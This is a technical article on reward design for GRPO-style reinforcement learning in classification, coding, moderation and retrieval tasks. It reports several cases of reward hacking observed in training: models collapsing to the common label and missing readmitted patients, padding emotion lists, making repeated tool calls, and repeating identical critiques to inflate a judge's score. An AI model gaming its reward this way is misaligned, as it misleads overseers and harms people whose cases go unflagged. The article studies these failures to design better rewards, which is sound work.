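| Probability of "not readmitted" | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with eight identical answers | 1% | 14% | 43% | 66% | 92% |

These groups give no training signal. At a probability of 0.99, they include 92% of the notes about returning patients, and all eight answers to each of these notes are wrong. The notes still contain the clue, but the model almost never tries the answer that would show the clue is useful.

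Partial credit does not help at this point, because it can separate wrong answers only if they differ, and these are all the same. When inputs have several labels, it can speed up the drift toward the most common label. For an article labelled *grain* and *wheat*, the answer *grain* scores 0.67 under F1 and 0 under exact match, so F1 lets more articles reinforce the common label.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this self-reinforcement in a small controlled experiment where three tokens were equally correct. Even when all three started with equal probability, one came up more often by chance, GRPO reinforced it more often, and the policy ended up producing almost nothing else. Tokens that became too improbable to be sampled did not recover. The policy stayed accurate because all three tokens were correct, but when labels are unbalanced, the same process makes the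 model stop predicting the rare ones.

### Credit for answers reached without reasoning

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, analyse the credit that goes to lucky answers. If a model reasons its way to the correct answer with probability *p*ᵣ, and otherwise hits it with probability *p*_g, its chance of being correct is

*p*ᵣ + (1 − *p*ᵣ)·*p*_g

On a question with four options, a model that reasons successfully 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random is right 32.5% of the time. Less than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning, yet all of them get the same reward. Unbalanced labels can lower that share further. If the model falls back on an answer that is right 78% of the time, only about one correct answer in eight comes from reasoning.

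Open-ended tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that 56% of about 7,500 MATH training problems had answers from a small range, such as integers up to 100 or simple fractions. Always answering "2" would score 2.69%. The share of problems with answers in the small range was highest at the easiest level (69.2%) and lowest at the hardest (45.9%), so a weak model gets answers right by luck mostly on the problems it is starting to solve. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a related pattern: models whose training reward levelled off quickly tended to reach correct answers through steps that did not support them.

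GRPO gives the most weight to a correct answer when it is rare within its group. In a group with *n*⁺ correct and *n*⁻ wrong rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of √(*n*⁻/*n*⁺). A lone correct answer among 16 therefore has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. On a four-option question, random guessing would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so a lone success is weak evidence of reasoning.

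Wang, Basu and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same weight and scales the wrong ones to balance them. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over eight math benchmarks from 34.24 to 36.61. Accuracy rose from 29.53 to 35.43 on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56.60 to 53.60 on the open-ended MATH-500. The gain on SAT-Math, from 65.62 to 71.88, may be only a few questions, since all published scores on that test are multiples of 1/64. DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, came close, averaging 36.27. These results therefore do not show that lucky guesses were the main problem.

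SignBalance might also make things worse when labels are unbalanced, though the experiments did not test this. In a group of 16 answers, GRPO gives the correct ones a total weight of 3.87, whether there is one or there are 15. SignBalance gives 15 correct answers 15 times the total weight of a single correct one. If the policy already favours the common label, groups with 15 correct answers come mostly from examples with common labels, and groups with one come mostly from examples with rare labels.

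### Micro and macro F1

Micro F1 can hide a collapse onto the most frequent labels because it pools all the decisions, so common labels dominate the score. The collapse is easier to notice in macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels and so gives a label with two examples as much weight as one with a thousand.

Suppose 80 of 100 articles have one common topic, and ten rare topics have two articles each. A model names one topic per article. It is right on 60 of the common articles and on one of the two for each rare topic. It gives each rare topic to two common articles by mistake, and calls the remaining ten rare articles common. Then it gives up reading and always names the common topic:

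| | F1, common topic | F1, each rare topic | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the articles | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Always names the common topic | 0.89 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

With one topic per article, the F1 of a single answer is either 1 or 0, so the average reward also rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Someone watching the reward and micro F1 would see ten points of progress.

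The Reuters-21578 news collection has this imbalance. In its standard training split, 2,877 of 7,769 labelled articles have the topic *earn* (company earnings), and nearly all of these have no other topic. A policy that always answers *earn* would therefore score about 0.37 under exact match, Jaccard and per-article F1, but its macro F1 over the collection's 90 topics would be about 0.006. NLPGym's best policy reached an F1 of 0.76 on Reuters topics, about twice the 0.37 from always answering *earn*, so it had learned much more than that *earn* is common.

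### Hospital readmission: a higher reward and fewer cases found

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of collapse. Its system, EXTC, is a 4-billion-parameter model that classifies long documents and explains its decisions. One task was the readmission problem, with 8,000 training notes, 1,000 test notes and a readmission rate of 22%. The model was first trained to imitate explanations from a larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the correct label and −1 for the wrong one. This reward gave no partial credit, but the drift described above can happen without it.

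When reinforcement learning began, only 28.5% of the notes produced groups with both right and wrong answers. To avoid wasting updates on the rest, Zhou, Chen and colleagues sampled six times as many notes as they needed and discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward. One version sampled notes regardless of label. The other, BD-GRPO (Balanced Dynamic GRPO), sampled and filtered each class separately, so a batch of 16 had eight notes from each class.

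The macro F1 scores of the three trained models are theirs. The other columns follow approximately from their published scores and the readmission rate:

| | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Readmissions found, of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.620 | 73% | 94 |
| Without class balancing | 0.586 | 80% | 40 |
| With class balancing | 0.652 | 78% | 87 |
| Always "not readmitted" | 0.44 | 78% | 0 |

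The model without class balancing predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Training increased its accuracy, which was what the reward measured, but the model found fewer than half as many of the readmitted patients as it had before training. This is reward hacking if the goal is to find those patients, but not if the goal is only to make as many correct predictions as possible.

Each version was trained once, with a single random seed. No run omitted both filtering and balancing, so the filter may have contributed to the drift. Groups with equal rewards slow the drift, and the filter replaces them with groups that still contribute to it.

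Class imbalance alone did not cause the collapse. In another task, which asks whether a contract supports a given statement, the rarest of three classes made up only 11% of the data, yet the version without class balancing did slightly better than the balanced one, with a macro F1 of 0.857 against 0.851. The model had already reached 0.817 on contracts before reinforcement learning, so the text gave it much better clues than the discharge notes did. This fits the explanation that the collapse depends on whether the model learns to use the text before it learns to guess the most frequent labels.

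### Medical coding: small losses on rare codes

The medical-coding study by Wang, Li and colleagues comes closer to partial credit, since its reward is the F1 of the codes on each note. They trained two models on discharge summaries from two hospital datasets, first with supervised training and then with GRPO. A third method, Progressive Hint Injection (PHI), adds hints about codes the model has missed. These are the results with the full list of codes:

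| Dataset and model size | Micro F1: supervised, GRPO, PHI | Macro F1: supervised, GRPO, PHI |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 1.5 billion | 36.3, 49.1, 49.8 | 10.1, 13.0, 14.1 |
| MIMIC-III, 4 billion | 45.8, 56.5, 56.6 | 17.4, 19.4, 20.0 |
| MIMIC-IV, 1.5 billion | 49.5, 53.3, 53.8 | 11.8, 10.8, 12.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, 4 billion | 52.0, 58.6, 58.7 | 20.0, 20.6, 21.2 |

GRPO raised both micro and macro F1 in three of the four rows. The exception is the smaller model on MIMIC-IV, where micro F1 rose by 3.8 points and macro F1 fell by 1.0. Its macro recall dropped from 12.8 to 10.7, while its micro recall fell only from 50.3 to 49.1, so most of the loss was on less common codes.

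A weaker version of the pattern appears when the task covers only the 50 most common codes. In all four comparisons, GRPO raised micro F1 but lowered macro F1 by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Precision rose and recall fell each time. The models were leaving out doubtful codes, which is a milder change than giving every patient the same diagnosis and may be what a hospital wants.

These results suggest that a per-note F1 reward improves performance on rare codes less than on common ones, and occasionally harms it, but none of them amounts to collapse. Scoring codes in groups by frequency would test this more directly than macro F1, which combines codes of every frequency. PLM-ICD, an older kind of classifier, had a macro F1 of 28.3 on MIMIC-III, compared with 20.0 for the best language model. The gap in micro F1 was much smaller (59.7 and 56.6). PLM-ICD computes a separate score for every code on every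 note, whereas a language model has to generate a rare code before any reward can reinforce it.

### Imaging guidelines: a model that had learned little

In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a scan is appropriate for a patient's condition. They took about 1,800 cases from American College of Radiology guidelines, each rated "Usually Appropriate", "May Be Appropriate" or "Usually Not Appropriate". About 64% of the cases were rated "Usually Not Appropriate". Their baseline reward gave credit for the correct rating and for correct formatting.

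The baseline model had a macro F1 of 33.5% and a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, of 37.1%. These scores are closer to those from picking one of the three ratings at random than to those from always giving the most common rating. Random picking would give about 30% and 36% if the two less common ratings are equally frequent, while always giving the most common rating would give about 26% and 50%. Tziakouri and Menolascina nevertheless describe the baseline's scores as not far from the latter. The model seems to have learned very little, and there is no sign that it exploited the common label.

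The model that gave the common rating, "Usually Not Appropriate", most of the time came from supervised training. It had a macro F1 of 36.7% and a weighted F1 of 56.2%. Models can therefore collapse to a common label without reinforcement learning.

Better information helped the reinforcement-learning models more than anything else. Adding summaries of the medical studies that the guidelines cite raised macro F1 to 45.6% under the same reward. Multiplying the reward for a correct rating by the similarity between the model's reasoning and the experts' made a correct guess worth less than a correct answer with good reasons, and macro F1 rose further, to 51.6%. This last model took 1.3 times as long to train as the baseline.

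### Balancing the batches

BD-GRPO balances each batch so that half the notes are about readmitted patients. This removes the net push towards "not readmitted", so the model can learn to use even a weak clue. In the readmission study, the model trained with BD-GRPO was about two points less accurate than the collapsed model.

The extra sampling also takes computing time, but filtering saved more time than it added. On the readmission task, BD-GRPO took 3.86 hours on four H100 processors. A version that balanced the classes but did not discard silent groups took 7.70 hours and three times as many steps, and reached a macro F1 of 0.645, almost as good as BD-GRPO's 0.652. These results suggest that balancing did most to prevent the collapse and filtering mainly saved time.

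Balancing is simple when each input has one label from a short list. It is harder with discharge summaries because each can have many codes, so a batch chosen because it contains a rare code will also contain many common ones.

### Weighting by rarity

A designer can instead keep the batches as they are and give rare labels more weight. If each label's weight is 1 divided by its share of the data, the 22 readmitted patients have the same total weight as the 78 others. But a label found once in a thousand examples would then get a weight of 1,000, and so would any example given that label by mistake.

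*DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gentler weight. It weights each kind of task, such as mathematics or film reviews, by log(1 + 1/*p*), where *p* is its share of the training examples. It does not weight the labels within a task. In the paper's experiments, one kind of task supplied 75% of the training examples and each of the others about 8.3%. The rare tasks got about three times the weight of the common one, whereas weighting by 1/*p* would have given them nine times the weight.

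Standard GRPO would cancel these weights when it divides by the standard deviation, so Zhou, Zhu and colleagues leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. They also give more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong.

Across six models, DISCO changed average accuracy by between −0.06 and +4.40 points compared with GRPO. A 0.6-billion-parameter model gained the most. When most of its training data was factual questions, its accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.90% to 82.60%. But its accuracy fell from 43.40% to 41.68% on MATH, and from 58.91% to 55.20% on the easier GSM8K problems, when most of the data was mathematics.

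Rarity weights alone had little effect on average accuracy in tests on three models, changing it by −0.26, +0.02 and +0.69 points. Much of DISCO's benefit therefore seems to depend on combining them with the difficulty weights. The reward was always exact match, so it is an open question whether DISCO would protect rare labels under an F1 reward.

*TARS* (2026) weights individual classes in image recognition. It scores each class by combining its rarity with the model's error rate on it before reinforcement learning, and amplifies the advantages only for classes that score above the median. This avoids giving extra weight to a rare class the model already recognises. The method requires an extra measurement before training, and the weights stay fixed even if the model's weak spots change.

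### Hints for missed labels

Increasing a label's reward weight doesn't help if the policy never produces that label, because the weight is multiplied by a reward of zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds artificial rewards to groups that give no training signal, which cut the collapse rate by 58–63% on math problems. But this method doesn't add new answers to a group, so a rare label that was missing from the group is still missing.

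PHI gives the model some of the correct labels as hints during training. After each round of training, Wang, Li and colleagues run the model on the training notes without hints and record the codes it missed. In the next round, about half the prompts list one to five of these codes and state that they apply to the patient. The sampling favours rare codes and codes the model often misses. The reward still compares the answer with the full list of correct codes, so the model can earn credit for a code it would not have produced unaided. The model gets no hints at test time.

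With the full list of codes, PHI raised macro F1 by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO, and micro F1 by 0.1 to 0.7. On the 50 most common codes, it raised macro F1 by 0.3 to 0.7 points but lowered micro F1 by 0.1 to 0.3. These gains are modest for the amount of computing required. GRPO on the full list took about 160 hours on four H100 processors, and PHI runs for three to five rounds, each with a full pass of GRPO and another check for missed codes. A model can also learn to copy hints instead of reading the notes, which is one reason to leave hints out of half the prompts.

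### Ratings that drift to the middle

Ratings have an order, so it seems fair to give partial credit for coming close. The safe answer then need not be the commonest one. Suppose a model has to grade an essay from 1 to 5 and thinks that 2 and 4 are equally likely:

| Reward | Expected reward for 2 | For 3 | For 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 − error/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
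| 1 − (error/4)² | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.875 |

With squared errors, the best answer is 3, a grade to which the model assigns no probability. Over a whole dataset, the best constant answer is the one nearest the mean if the reward is based on squared error, and the median if it is based on absolute error. If 10% of essays deserve a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, always answering 3 earns 0.80 with absolute errors and 0.925 with squared errors, so a model can gain little more by reading the essays.

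*Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models that predict numbers, such as a person's age, from data with few extreme cases. Its reward compares a whole batch of predictions *q* with the true values *y*, using the concordance correlation coefficient:

2·Cov(*q*, *y*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*y*) + (mean of *q* − mean of *y*)²)

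If every prediction is the same, the covariance with the true grades is zero, and so is the score. Suppose half the essays in a batch have a true grade of 2 and half have a true grade of 4. Predicting 3 for every essay scores 0, predicting 2.5 for the weaker essays and 3.5 for the better ones scores 0.8, and only the correct grades score 1. Assigning random grades does not help either, because they have no covariance with the true grades on average.

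The method needs several sampled predictions per input, though four were about enough. Training on the age data took about three hours, compared with 30 minutes for supervised training of the same model. A prediction's reward also depends on the rest of its batch, so the same grade for the same essay can receive different rewards at different training steps.

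## Listing too many labels or claims

A model can also raise its reward by making its answers longer. Under F1, adding a second label raises the expected score if that label is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Some scorers penalize extra items less than F1 does, or not at all. Models trained on such scores have produced long lists of emotion words, critiques and tool calls.

Two of the systems below take video as input, but they output text labels and their rewards depend only on those labels, so the arithmetic is the same as for news topics.

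### Emotion words that cost nothing

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a short video clip. The model can use any words, so the scorer groups similar ones, which lets an answer of *joyful* match a reference of *happy*. It reduces each word to a base form (*happiness* becomes *happy*) and replaces synonyms with one standard word. It then replaces that word with a broad emotion using an emotion wheel, a chart with broad emotions at the centre and finer shades around the edge. After removing duplicates, it computes F1 between the predicted and reference sets of broad emotions. The reward is the average F1 over five wheels.

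Suppose the reference is *surprised*, *nervous* and *dissatisfied*, and the model answers *surprised*, *astonished*, *nervous*, *anxious*, *dissatisfied* and *displeased*. If each pair of synonyms falls into one group, the six words count as three correct items and F1 is 1, the same score the model would have earned by listing only the three reference words.

So adding synonyms doesn't lower the score, but training will push a model to add them only if they raise it. Lian and colleagues point out that more words make a match more likely. A guess is more likely to match a broad group than an exact word, so more guesses are probable enough to raise the expected F1. Two words that share a group on one wheel can also belong to separate groups on another, where the second word may match when the first doesn't.

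The trained model produced long lists full of near-synonyms, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

### Three length penalties

To shorten the lists, Lian and colleagues multiplied the F1 score by a penalty. If the answer has *m* words and the reference has *n*, the penalty is 1 as long as *m* is no larger than *n*. For longer answers they tried three formulas:

*P*₁ = 1/(*m* − *n* + 1)

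*P*₂ = *n*/*m*

*P*₃ = log *n* / log *m*

| | Six words, reference of three | Four words, reference of three | Two words, reference of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *P*₂ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| *P*₃ | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0 |

The six-word answer above has an F1 of 1, so its reward falls to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.61. Even under *P*₃, a three-word answer now earns more if its F1 is above 0.61.

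Lian and colleagues describe *P*₁ as the strictest penalty and *P*₃ as the loosest. This ordering holds when the reference has at least three words. With a one-word reference, log *n* is zero, and *P*₃ gives no credit to any longer answer, however accurate.

These are the scores on 532 test clips:

| Penalty | Single run | Mean of three runs | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported | yes |
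| *P*₁ | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 | no |
| *P*₂ | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 | no |
| *P*₃ | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 | no |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. *P*₁ also caused what Lian and colleagues call "reward degradation", so they prefer *P*₂ or *P*₃. The repeat runs showed no clear difference between those two.

The penalties appear to lower the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points. But the test grouped words the same way as the reward, so the score of 68.39 includes any points that long lists gained from this grouping. Some of the lost points may have come from reward hacking that the penalties removed. The drop is small compared with the gain over the earlier AffectGPT model, which was trained without reinforcement learning and scored 62.52.

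The over-listing did not disappear entirely. Lian and colleagues also tested their model on four sentiment datasets, where the answer is either positive or negative. It averaged 83.0, compared with 84.2 for AffectGPT. They attribute this partly to the model listing fine-grained emotions when one simple label would be enough.

Another way to penalize synonyms is to count every word of the answer when computing precision. The six-word answer then has three matches among six predicted items, so its F1 is 2 × 3/(6 + 3) = 0.67. This method counts repeats because it treats the answer as a list rather than as a set, as the original score does.

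### Repeated tool calls

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of counting. Their model answers chemistry questions by calling software tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference list of tool calls, which has 3.15 calls on average.

The first reward was recall, the share of reference tool calls that the model made with the right arguments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this reward made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. Its recall was 98%, but its precision was 20%. In 97% of attempts, it used all its allowed calls without answering the question.

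Three rewards based on F1 brought the average down to between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and the model always answered. Two of these rewards did not score the answer, but a model can stop calling tools only by answering, so lowering the reward for extra calls still encouraged it to answer.

One of the F1 rewards counts calls as a list, so a model that makes three correct calls twice each scores 0.67. The other two are set-based, counting each tool name once, so they don't penalize repeats. Repeats still stayed at or below 3.9% under all three rewards. Repeating a call could not raise the score under the set-based rewards, whereas an extra emotion word could still produce a match. That may be why the emotion model padded its answers and this one did not, although 100 training steps may also have been too few for it to find a loophole.

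### Critiques: first too many, then the same one again

A reward model scores other models' answers during their training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one that reads two answers to the same request, critiques them and then picks the better one. Rewarding the model only for picking correctly would also reward lucky guesses. The team found that one existing 7-billion-parameter reward model gave flawed critiques in 44% of the cases where it picked correctly.

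They therefore added a bonus for critiques that resemble those of human annotators. A separate language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their similarity. A wrong pick earns 0, while a right pick earns 1, plus the bonus if the similarity is above 0.5.

Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's arguments that appear in the model's critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

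A score that grades existing answers well can still be a bad reward, because training changes the answers. Recall had seemed a good choice because, on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as right or wrong, the strongest judge agreed with the labels 94% of the time when it used recall over all the human arguments, and 86% of the time when it used F1. But the model that wrote those critiques had not been trained to maximise recall, which would have rewarded padding.

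The next measure was F1. After longer training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long and its critique reward kept rising, but its picks got worse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues do not explain how repetition raised the score. The judge may have counted every copy as a separate match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, so the model gets no bonus. If it writes the correct point three times, three of its five points count as matches. Precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55, which is enough for the bonus. The repetition may instead have fooled a second model, which they had trained to predict the bonus on examples without human critiques.

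Their remedy was to tell the judge to check first whether the model repeats the same arguments.

Each change penalised one kind of extra text but not another. Recall doesn't penalise extra text at all. F1 penalises points that match no human argument, but not copies of a matching point, because the copies also match. A repetition check catches copies, but a model might next learn to reword a point, and then the judge has to recognise the two versions as the same. Merging duplicates before counting would remove the gain from repeating a point but, as with the emotion words, would not penalise the copies. To discourage them, the scorer has to count each copy as an error.

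The critique bonus helped despite these problems. The finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.634 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.616 for a version trained without the bonus. Each training step took 26% longer than with a reward for the pick alone.

### Exact match and Jaccard in video moderation

The video-safety model that Yang and colleagues trained gives each video any of six labels, such as violence or misinformation, or none. They compared an exact-match reward, the Jaccard index (a Tversky reward whose weights for wrong labels, *a*, and missed labels, *b*, both stay at 1) and a Tversky reward whose weights change during training. All the reinforcement-learning runs began from the same model, after one pass of supervised training. These are the results on 820 real videos:

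| Training | Jaccard | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass (starting point) | 44.33 | 38.47 |
| Supervised, three passes | 67.93 | 71.05 |
| Exact match | 63.36 | 63.88 |
| Jaccard, fixed weights | 70.09 | 63.88 |
| Adaptive weights, shared by all labels | 75.44 | 76.10 |
| Adaptive weights, separate for each label | 75.15 | 76.61 |

Replacing the exact-match reward with a Jaccard reward raised the Jaccard score by 6.73 points but left macro F1, which weights every label equally, unchanged. The model got more credit per video without getting better at the average label. The identical macro F1 scores are probably a coincidence, but in a second test on AI-generated videos, the Jaccard score also rose, from 62.23 to 69.12, while macro F1 fell slightly, from 64.79 to 64.38.

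With a different base model, the Jaccard reward raised the Jaccard score from 64.70 to 67.32 but lowered macro F1 from 71.37 to 65.61, a decline that the Jaccard score alone would not have revealed. From the same starting point, the exact-match reward lowered the Jaccard score to 59.95 and macro F1 to 56.79.

The adaptive rewards did much better than the fixed ones on both base models, but their advantage over longer supervised training was less consistent. On the second base model, three passes of supervised training reached a macro F1 of 77.30, higher than either adaptive version (75.25 and 76.09).

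### How the adaptive weights work

The designer chooses a target for the number of missed labels per wrong label. A target of 1 asks for equal numbers of both errors, and a target of 0.2 asks for one missed label for every five wrong ones. A feedback controller then adjusts the weights after every training step:

1. It counts the wrong labels and the missed labels in all the rollouts of that step.
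2. It updates a running average of each count, with a weight of 95% on the old average and 5% on the new count.
3. It divides the average for missed labels by the average for wrong labels. Call the result *r*, and the target *r*\*.
4. It adds 0.01 × (log *r* − log *r*\*) to a running total *u*, which starts at zero.
5. It sets the new weights to *b* = 2/(1 + e^(−*u*)) and *a* = 2 − *b*.

At *u* = 0, both weights are 1. If the target is 1 but the model misses three labels for every wrong one it adds, log *r* is 1.10 and *u* rises by 0.011 each step. After one step, the weights are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 1.01. If the imbalance lasts for 100 steps, *u* reaches 1.10 and the weights become *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, so a missed label is penalized three times as heavily as a wrong one. *u* keeps growing until the model's errors shift.

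The factor of 0.01 controls how quickly the error ratio reaches its target. Yang and colleagues found that factors of 0.1 and 0.2 got it there sooner but made it swing back and forth afterwards.

In the version with separate weights, each label has its own counts, target and running total. The reward is still a single Tversky score, but each error is penalized according to its own label's weight.

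The reason adaptive weights improved the results so much is not obvious. The run with fixed Jaccard weights ended with almost balanced errors, at 0.97 missed labels for each wrong one, so a better final balance cannot be the reason. Yang and colleagues suggest that rebalancing the two kinds of error during training gives the model a more informative signal. Separate weights for each label are not essential, since the version with shared weights did about as well.

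### Steering precision and recall

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a designer can use the weights to choose between precision and recall. In this table, the settings in the top rows should favour recall and those in the bottom rows should favour precision:

| Fixed weights, *a* : *b* | Precision | Recall | Adaptive target | Precision | Recall | Achieved ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
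| 1 : 5 | 81.2 | 73.2 | 0.2 | 66.3 | 86.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 : 2 | 79.1 | 69.9 | 0.5 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 0.76 |
| 1 : 1 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 1 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 0.84 |
| 2 : 1 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 2 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 1.40 |
| 5 : 1 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 5 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 1.75 |

Fixed weights did not steer the model predictably. A fivefold penalty for missed labels gave the highest precision of the five settings, and a fivefold penalty for wrong labels gave the highest recall. Both results are the opposite of what the weights should produce. With adaptive weights, recall fell from each row of the table to the next, while precision rose overall, though not at every step.

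GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the failure. Suppose half the answers in a group name both correct labels and half miss one. The incomplete answers earn 0.50 with *a* = *b* = 1 and 0.17 with *b* = 5, but in both cases the complete answers get an advantage of +1 and the incomplete ones get −1. The weights matter only in groups with more varied scores, such as those where some answers miss a label and others add a wrong one. The adaptive version has the same limitation, but it keeps changing the weights as long as the errors are off target. Yang and colleagues report one result per setting, so some of the irregularity in the results may be noise.

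The achieved ratios stayed closer to 1 than the targets did. For example, a target of 5 produced a ratio of 1.75. Yang and colleagues therefore advise training several models with different targets and measuring their precision and recall on separate data.

Such training takes a lot of compute. Training one model and changing its decision threshold afterwards would take less, but this did not work for the model trained with fixed Jaccard weights. When Yang and colleagues raised the threshold on its label probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, recall stayed at 73.58 throughout and precision only moved from 72.26 to 72.43. The model was so confident in nearly every decision that moving the threshold changed almost none of them.

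Designers can deliberately encourage over-prediction by setting separate targets for each label. In one run, Yang and colleagues asked for higher precision on misinformation and higher recall on extreme content. Precision on misinformation rose from 55% to 70%, with recall almost unchanged. Recall on extreme content rose from 79% to 95%, but precision fell from 80% to 32%. The model found 122 of the 129 extreme videos, up from 102, but its false alarms rose from about 25 to about 262. A video service for children might accept this if people review the flagged videos. This over-prediction is not reward hacking, because the designer asked for higher recall, but the designer may not have expected so many false alarms.

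### Extracted events and retrieved passages

*EAGER* (2026) trains a model to extract events from text, along with their arguments, such as the people and places involved. F1 already lowers the score for wrong extractions, and *EAGER* adds a further reward that shrinks when the model extracts too much:

1 − (excess events + excess arguments) / (reference events + reference arguments)

The lowest possible value is 0. If the reference has two events and six arguments and the model extracts four events and ten arguments, the excess is six, and this reward is 0.25. A second reward, for coverage, keeps the model from extracting too few items. It rises until the model has produced as many events and arguments as the reference has, and then stays constant. Both rewards depend on the number of items, not on whether they are correct. In this example, two wrong events of permitted types with six wrong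 arguments would earn the maximum on both, so only the F1 part of the reward would penalize the errors.

In search tasks, recall usually matters more than precision, because a missing passage can make a question unanswerable, while an extra one does little harm. But recall alone would reward selecting every passage, so *LongRLVR* (2026) uses the F-beta score, a version of F1 that can give recall more weight. With beta set to 2, F-beta equals the Tversky index with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8.

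This reduces the penalty for selecting extra passages. If exactly one passage is relevant and the model selects it along with five others, F-beta is 0.50, while F1 would be 0.29. When only one of two passages is relevant, a model gains from adding the second if it is more than a fifth as likely to be relevant as the first. *LongRLVR* also gives part of the passage reward only when the final answer is right, so a model gets less reward if it selects good passages and then ignores them.

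*Harness-1* (2026) applies the same F-beta score to the documents that a search agent keeps at the end, with a weight of 0.7, and adds recall over the whole search with a weight of 0.3. A document that the agent finds and then discards can therefore still earn credit. An agent that keeps nothing gets −0.2, which discourages it from avoiding wrong documents by returning none.

Other designers subtract a penalty directly. *DynaSearcher* (2025) subtracts a retrieval penalty from the recall reward to stop its agent from pursuing recall alone. *RecaLLM* (2026) rewards a model for quoting relevant passages while it reasons, but lowers the reward as the density of quotations rises.

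*ZeroSearch* (2025) trained an agent to answer questions after searching, with exact match as the first reward. The agent often wrote very long answers, which increased the chance of including the right one. Strict exact match would give these answers no reward, so the scorer presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. The paper then switched to token F1, which penalizes extra words.

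### Citations and supported claims

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with a reward that encouraged citations without checking them. The number of citations per answer rose about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609. On 84 test questions, the trained model's answers contained 12 case names. All 12 passed a check of their form, but five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*, which looks like a memorised pattern. The program that extracted the names cut some short, so not all the odd ones are inventions. For example, *Shoe v. Washington* is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real case.

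In *DR Tulu* (2025), a model writes research reports in which every citation must point to a passage the model retrieved, so invented sources fail. For each claim, a judge then rates whether the cited passages support it (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant to it (1 or 0). But the judge reads all of a claim's passages as one text, so an irrelevant passage beside a good one may not lower the score.

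The judge in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counts how many of the required facts the citations cover, then checks for padding with a separate grade from 0 to 3 for redundant and irrelevant citations. The grade depends on the proportion of such citations, with cutoffs at roughly a quarter and a half. A citation is redundant if it repeats information that another one provides.

Penalizing unsupported claims does not ensure that a model looks for support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a customer-support agent on the F1 of the claims in its answers. In early runs, the agent nearly stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The paper countered this with a retrieval bonus of 0.2 × *p* × *q*, where *p* is the precision of the answer and *q* is the share of the relevant sections the agent retrieved. Multiplying by *p* prevents the agent from earning the full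 bonus by looking up everything and then making unsupported claims.

The total reward cannot exceed 1, so the bonus also weakens the incentive to give a complete answer. An agent with perfect precision and full retrieval reaches the maximum at an F1 of 0.8, which requires only two thirds of the reference claims. A larger bonus would lower that threshold, so the designers kept the bonus at 0.2.

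## Rewards for sharing words with a reference text

When the right answer is a sentence, a scorer can give partial credit by counting the words a model's answer shares with a reference text. This takes almost no computing time and needs no second model to judge the answer. But leaving out "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the scorer counts it as only one missing word.

### What the overlap scores count

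Token Jaccard and token F1 apply the formulas for label sets to words, without regard to word order. Token Jaccard counts each distinct word once, while most token F1 scorers count every occurrence. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) instead computes token F1 over sets of words, after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation.

BLEU comes from machine translation and does take some account of order. It compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, for lengths one to four. If *p*ₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then

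BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

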